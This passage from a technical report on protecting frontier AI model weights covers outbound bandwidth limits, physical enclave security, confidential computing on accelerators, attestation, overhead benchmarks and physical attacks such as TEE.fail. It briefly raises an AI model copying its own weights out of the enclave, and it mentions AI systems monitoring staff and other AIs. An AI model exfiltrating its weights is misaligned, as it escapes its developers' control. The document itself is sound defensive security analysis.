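**Stolen hardware.** The limit applies only to network connections, so it does not stop someone from carrying a disk out of the enclave. Carrying out a 2-terabyte drive in one minute moves data at 33 gigabytes per second. The draft therefore adds physical security around the enclave. People enter through a small room with two interlocking doors, which prevents anyone from slipping in behind someone else. Only people with the highest of the draft's five levels of vetting may enter without an escort, and even they must be in pairs. Anthropic added data-centre physical security to its goals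 in October 2026, as it began to build more of its own sites.

Requiring large transfers to go by physical media adds to this problem, because disks full of weights then routinely pass through the loading dock. Encryption protects a disk stolen in transit as long as the key travels separately, but it does not help if the person who packs the disk also controls the key.

An employee who can approve transfers or replace the limiting device can defeat the limit without breaking into anything. Two people must approve operations on the weights, and at least one of them must come from the most thoroughly vetted group. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to withstand a leading state, and ask whether governments would have to take part. As part of its response, Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical AI development work by January 2027,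 which AI systems would search for suspicious behaviour by staff and by other AI systems.

An AI model may try to copy its own weights out of the enclave. The draft counts this as an insider threat, but version 0.1 has no measures specifically against it. The outbound limit should help without any changes, because the rate is the same whoever sends the data.

**Small secrets.** Even at 10 kilobytes per second, an intruder can send out 864 megabytes a day, enough for passwords, encryption keys and probably all the source code a company uses to train its models. The 4-gigabyte add-on described earlier would take less than five days. The draft lists AI research and software among the assets it protects, since a rival could use them to build a similar model, but a limit based on the size of the weights gives them almost no protection. Their security depends on the isolation of the outer network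 and on the people who use it.

**Imitation.** A distillation attack needs only the model's answers. The million answers in the earlier example, about 4 gigabytes of text, could leave in less than five days under a limit of 10 kilobytes per second. Checking that the answers came from the model would not stop the attack either, because it uses the model's real answers.

The internal design protects against imitation better than a public service can. Its answers stay on the isolated outer network, where only staff and approved systems can read them. The draft protects outputs as well as weights because others could use the outputs to copy the model's abilities. A public service gives its answers to anyone who pays, so it still depends on its gateway to detect imitators.

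## Keeping weights readable only inside the chip

An outbound limit slows a thief who can already read the weights. A developer could instead make the weights unreadable on most of the machines that hold them. This approach challenges the first premise of the argument against weight enclaves, that every machine handling protected information belongs inside the enclave. If only the accelerators can decrypt the weights, the storage system, the network and the hosts (the ordinary servers that accelerators plug into) handle only ciphertext, which is useless without the key.

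Encryption routinely protects data on disks and network links, but a processor has to decrypt numbers before it can multiply them. Confidential computing protects data during computation by keeping it in hardware-isolated memory that the machine's operator and operating system cannot read. Guo and Tomlinson suggest using it in AI data centres along with a hardware root of trust, which is a component that attackers cannot alter and that checks software before it runs.

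### From the checkpoint to the answer

In its strictest form, the method works as follows:

1. The developer encrypts each checkpoint and keeps the key on a separate key server.
2. The manufacturer builds a different secret key into every accelerator, which gives the chip an identity that nobody can copy by software.
3. When the accelerator starts, it records which firmware (built-in software) it has loaded and signs that record with a key derived from its built-in one. This signed statement is called an attestation.
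4. The key server checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the firmware is an approved version and that the chip's protections are on. It then sends the checkpoint key in a form that only this accelerator can open.
5. The host copies the encrypted weights into the accelerator's memory. The accelerator blocks the host from that memory and only then decrypts the weights.
6. Accelerators that share a model encrypt everything they send one another.
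7. The accelerator encrypts its results before it lets the host collect them.

The accelerator must block the host before decrypting the weights, because otherwise the host could copy them before it is blocked. During training, the accelerator must also encrypt every new checkpoint before the checkpoint leaves the chip.

Attestation lets the developer verify which chip it is dealing with and what firmware is running, but not whether that firmware has flaws, so someone still has to decide which versions to trust.

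### What current chips do

Nvidia introduced confidential computing on its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The company publishes few details and keeps most of the relevant software closed. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) therefore reconstructed the H100's design in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting messages between its parts and comparing them with Nvidia's patents. They found evidence that one small security processor on the chip has sole access to the built-in key and produces the attestation.

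The H100 cannot follow the strict sequence because it depends on the host's main processor. That processor has to run a confidential virtual machine, whose memory it encrypts so that the server's administrators cannot read it. Intel's version of this technology is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV. The virtual machine holds the weights before they go to the GPU and encrypts them again for the transfer. The weights are therefore readable in both the virtual machine and the GPU, and an intruder who breaks into the virtual machine can take them without attacking the GPU. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen papers on security flaws in the Intel and AMD technologies.

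Sources disagree about whether the weights are encrypted in the GPU's own memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes them as encrypted there, while *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) says the GPU keeps them readable behind a hardware barrier that blocks outside access. The second account is more likely, since it agrees with the detailed study of the H100. The difference hardly matters for a remote intruder, but if the second account is right, someone who could tap the memory chips directly would find readable weights. Tapping them would be difficult because the memory is in the same sealed package as the processor.

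The generations differ more in how they treat groups of GPUs. With Hopper, a customer who wanted several connected GPUs had to take the whole connected set, and the design treated the links between them as private because no other customer could use them. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts these links, so an operator can divide eight connected GPUs among several customers in groups of one, two or four. Yin and Wang point out that a gap remains because the operator's software controls the switches between the GPUs, and a customer's attestation does not cover that software or the routes it sets. Encryption should stop a wrongly routed message from revealing weights, but the customer cannot check how the switches are set up.

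In January 2026 Nvidia said its newest generation, Rubin, would extend confidential computing to a full rack of 72 GPUs, including their main processors and links. This is Nvidia's own description, and the tests described below all used earlier chips.

Other designs depend less on a separate processor maker. In *Ascend-CC*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) compare more than a dozen of them. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from Apple devices, isolates a whole server built on the company's own chips and supports remote attestation. A design for the British company Graphcore's accelerators requires trust only in the accelerator, not in the host. It prepares the model as an encrypted program in a secure setting, then sends it to the chip. Dhar and colleagues object that this design needs extensive hardware changes and does not let engineers work with the accelerator interactively.

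### What it costs to run

Two sets of tests on Blackwell GPUs compared the same work with confidential computing on and off. Asad and Grunseid used one server with eight B200 GPUs, and Yin and Wang used mainly the newer B300. Both pairs work for confidential computing companies, Confidential.ai and Phala, so they have some interest in showing that the overhead is manageable.

| Test | Cost of confidential computing |
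|---|---|
| Serving a 229-billion-parameter model on four B200s, long answers | 1.5% less output |
| The same model on eight B200s, long answers | About 3% less output |
| The same model on eight B200s, short answers | 14% less output |
| Serving an 8-billion-parameter model on one B200, standard software | 34–39% less output |
| Serving on B300s, various models and settings | 13–27% less output |
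| Training a 41-billion-parameter model on eight B200s, 16-bit | 13% more time per step |
| The same training with 8-bit arithmetic | 24% more time per step |
| Training a 43-billion-parameter model with experts on eight B200s | 11% more time per step |

In the table, long answers are 2,048 tokens and short answers are 256. Both cases use 32 requests at a time, with 1,024 tokens in each request.

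The calculations hardly slow down. On the B300, large matrix multiplications ran at 99.8 percent of normal speed. The delays come from moving data and instructions across protected boundaries. Each instruction from the main processor to a B200 took about 12 microseconds longer, and standard serving software sent about 185 of them for each step of generating text. That adds roughly 2.2 milliseconds to a step that otherwise takes 4.5. Engineers can avoid most of this delay by bundling the instructions and letting the GPU keep calculating while the main processor collects the previous token.

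With such changes, Asad and Grunseid reduced the loss on a single GPU to around 1 percent or less in most tests. They measured this on a 72-billion-parameter model, whose longer steps would hide a fixed delay better than those of the small model in the table. However, they report that the time per token on a single GPU returned to normal after the same fix, so the improvement is probably real. Yin and Wang recovered 57 percent of the loss in one test by changing a single setting. Many of their figures come from single runs, so they are better evidence of large effects than of exact percentages.

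A developer serving its model on 100,000 accelerators would need about 3,100 more to make up for a 3 percent loss, and about 37,000 more to make up for a 27 percent loss. The loss could also grow as chips improve. With similar software, it was about 10 percent on a slower Blackwell card and 26 percent on the B300, because the faster chip finished its calculations sooner while the delays at the boundary stayed the same.

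Loading weights onto a confidential chip can also be slow. A 120-billion-parameter model took 287 seconds to load onto a confidential B300 with the usual software and 8.4 seconds with software written for the purpose. The slower time could be acceptable for a service that loads its model once a week, but a large training run has to reload weights after every failure. At Llama 3's rate of about eight unexpected interruptions a day, loading with the usual software would take about 38 minutes a day.

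The most important overhead for training is still unmeasured. The results in the table come from one server, where the GPUs exchange data over encrypted links. Training a leading model takes thousands of servers, which normally exchange data by remote direct memory access. Confidential computing blocks that route on these machines, so the data must pass through the main processor at each end. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second between a protected GPU and its host.

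As a rough example, suppose the trillion-parameter model runs as eight replicas, each split among 128 chips. To combine gradients and share the updated weights, each chip has to send about 27 gigabytes per step. At 10 gigabytes per second, this takes up 2.7 seconds of a 20-second step, unless the chip can calculate while it sends. Full sharding across all the servers would be impractical because each server would have to take in the whole 2 terabytes at least once per step. That would take its eight chips 25 seconds, longer than the step itself.

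Better software or hardware may shorten these times. Yin and Wang reached 34 gigabytes per second by running several processes at once. An emerging standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol, would let a GPU and a network card exchange data directly within the protected area, but the tested machines did not support it. If a developer could keep the slowdown across thousands of servers to the 13 percent measured on one, a 60-day training run would take about eight days longer.

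Engineers would also have fewer tools for finding out why a training run is slow or producing bad results. Nvidia's confidential mode disables detailed performance tracing and precise timers on the GPU, because an attacker could use them to learn about protected data.

### What the SL5 draft wants from a chip

Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to protect weights even when an attacker controls the host, taps the cables between chips or attacks the chip itself. The accelerator should control which memory the host can reach, and host administrators should not be able to override this. It should store its keys where the host cannot read them and accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer. Accelerators should also verify one another's identity before exchanging data, without relying on the host to confirm it.

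Current products don't meet these standards, according to the draft. Its first criticism is that Nvidia's Blackwell relies on the main processor's isolation to protect the GPU's memory and to check code. A flaw in Intel's or AMD's technology could therefore expose the weights even if the Nvidia chip itself had no flaw.

The draft also objects that manufacturers don't promise protection against physical attacks, but this is slightly too broad. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's protections are meant to withstand someone who watches the traffic between the processor and the GPU, or who removes and reinstalls the GPU, but not someone who opens the chip's package to probe the circuits or memory inside. An attacker with a state's resources might attempt that, so the draft calls for chips that detect tampering and possibly erase their secrets in response.

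Its remaining criticism is that operations the developer has approved can leak data when combined. An accelerator must be able to copy data from one part of its memory to another and to return results. A hostile host could instruct it to copy some of the weights into the memory area for results and then return them. The accelerator would encrypt those results for the customer, but that wouldn't protect the weights if the customer is working with the attacker.

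The draft suggests two remedies. Firmware could check that operations run only in an approved order. The developer could instead combine many operations into one larger program, called a fused kernel, and verify that it cannot leak data, either by itself or together with other approved programs. Fused kernels do not require the chip maker's help, but they may take more work to build. Either remedy is easier for a finished model, which repeats much the same operations for every token, than for research, where engineers keep changing the operations. Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question whether such checks are feasible for training and for studying a model's internal calculations.

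### The Ascend-CC design

The draft cites Ascend-CC, a research design from Huawei's Zurich research centre and ETH Zurich, to show that an accelerator can do without the host's protection. Dhar and colleagues built it by changing the firmware and supporting software of an existing Huawei accelerator, the Ascend 910A. The design follows the strict sequence closely, and the accelerator is the only hardware in the data centre that the model's owner has to trust.

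The owner encrypts both the weights and the small programs that perform each operation. It also uses a key it shares with the accelerator to calculate a code from the programs in their correct order. If the host changes, removes or rearranges the programs, the code no longer matches and the accelerator refuses to decrypt the weights. The SL5 draft refers to this kind of order check.

When the host asks the accelerator to run the model, the accelerator first removes the host's access to the relevant memory. It then checks the operations, decrypts the weights and the user's input, and calculates the answer. It encrypts the answer with the user's key before letting the host read it. The host regains access to the memory that held the weights only after the accelerator has erased or re-encrypted them.

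In tests, the design generally added less than 0.1 percent to the time that language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters took to answer. It added up to 16 percent with a much smaller model and very short inputs, because the fixed work of encrypting and checking made up a larger share of the calculation.

These results do not show that the design would work for a leading model. Dhar and colleagues tested one accelerator with 32 gigabytes of memory, handling one request at a time, and the largest model filled most of that memory. The trillion-parameter model would need many accelerators that could encrypt the links between them and check one another. The tests covered only running trained models, not training them. The design does not address side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from signs such as timing or power use.

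| What the SL5 draft asks for | Nvidia Blackwell | Ascend-CC |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in identity and attestation | Yes | Yes |
| Isolation that does not depend on the host's processor | No | Yes |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Yes | Not tested |
| A check on the order of operations | No | Yes |
| Resistance to someone who opens the chip | Outside its promises | Assumes the chip is sound |

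No design in the table meets every requirement. According to the draft, developers cannot influence a chip after its maker has finalized the design. The draft does not settle whether suitable accelerators will exist by the time companies need them.

### Cheap attacks on the host's memory

Breaking into a chip's package is difficult and may destroy the chip. A server's main memory is much easier to reach because it sits on removable modules outside the processor. This makes Nvidia's dependence on the main processor a more serious weakness.

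In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix announced an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access to a server and equipment costing less than $1,000, they extracted secret keys from the protected areas of current Intel and AMD processors. The affected technologies included Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. In some cases they obtained the keys that sign attestations and showed that these keys could also undermine Nvidia's confidential computing. Shortly before, a European team had defeated Intel and AMD protections on servers with an older type of memory, using a device costing about $50.

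Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it did not plan a fix. This is consistent with what the companies had promised, but it is still a problem for a developer that chose confidential computing because it did not trust the technicians at a rented data centre, who have physical access to the hardware.

A stolen attestation key can do more harm than the loss of one server, because whoever has it can make an unprotected computer look like a protected one. A key server that accepts the signature may then send that computer the checkpoint key. The developer can reduce this risk by releasing keys only to machines in its own inventory, over connections from known sites. It also needs guards and escorts wherever the hosts are, because an attacker of the kind the SL5 draft assumes could easily afford the equipment, and the main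 obstacle is getting near the server.

### Would an encrypted host leave the scope?

If the weights were CUI, a host that carried only ciphertext would still be in scope under the CMMC tests, because the Department of War treats encrypted CUI as CUI and the host would store and transmit it. In Nvidia's current design, the host holds more than ciphertext, because the confidential virtual machine keeps readable weights in the host's memory. In the hypothetical cluster of 8,192 accelerators, all 1,350 assets in scope would stay in scope, and the developer would have to add the servers that check attestations to that scope.

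A test based on which machines can *read* the weights would exclude the 80 storage servers, 160 switches and six data transfer servers, as long as they never had a key. With a design like Ascend-CC, it would also exclude the main processors of the 1,024 accelerator servers. It would still include the 8,192 accelerators and whatever decides which of them receives a key. The first premise would then cover far less equipment and software, but the same number of accelerators.

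The department could adopt such a test for AI weights when it writes the framework required by section 1513, but it would have reason to be cautious. Encrypted weights are only as safe as their key, which is typically 32 bytes long. At an outbound limit of 8 kilobytes per second, the 4-bit weights would take two years to leave, but the key could leave in four thousandths of a second. If the developer had been guarding the encrypted checkpoints less closely because they were encrypted, a thief might already have a copy. Changing the key afterwards would not protect that copy.

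Key servers therefore need stronger protection than any single accelerator. The developer can use a different key for each checkpoint, so that one stolen key does not expose them all. It can also keep the master key in a device that never reveals it, and require two people to approve any change to the rules for releasing keys. CMMC already classifies a key server as a security protection asset, but it applies the same requirements whether the server guards one drawing or a model worth billions of dollars.

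**Attestation services**, which are also security protection assets, check whether a chip is genuine and its firmware is on an approved list. An intruder who added a malicious version to that list could make the key server release keys without breaking any encryption. When someone discovers a flaw in approved firmware, rejecting that version at once may leave thousands of accelerators unable to obtain keys until engineers update them, but continuing to accept it lets a hostile host deliberately install the flawed firmware, which still has a valid signature.

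**Firmware suppliers** are harder to fit into CMMC. The accelerator accepts any firmware its manufacturer has signed, so someone who stole the signing key, or pressured the company to use it, could produce validly signed firmware that leaks weights. Guo and Tomlinson rank threats to firmware among the most significant that AI data centres face. But a manufacturer that only sells chips and publishes updates has none of the developer's CUI or security data on its systems, so it is not an external service provider. It might become one if it also ran the attestation service, because it would then receive information about how the developer's machines are configured.

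A CMMC assessment could thus examine every switch that carries ciphertext without examining the company whose signature all the accelerators accept. The SL5 draft goes further by requiring developers to assess their suppliers continuously, inspect critical hardware before using it, and have chip makers guard against tampering during design and manufacture. These checks may catch a counterfeit or altered chip, but they are less likely to catch a flaw in genuine firmware, most of which Nvidia does not let its customers read.
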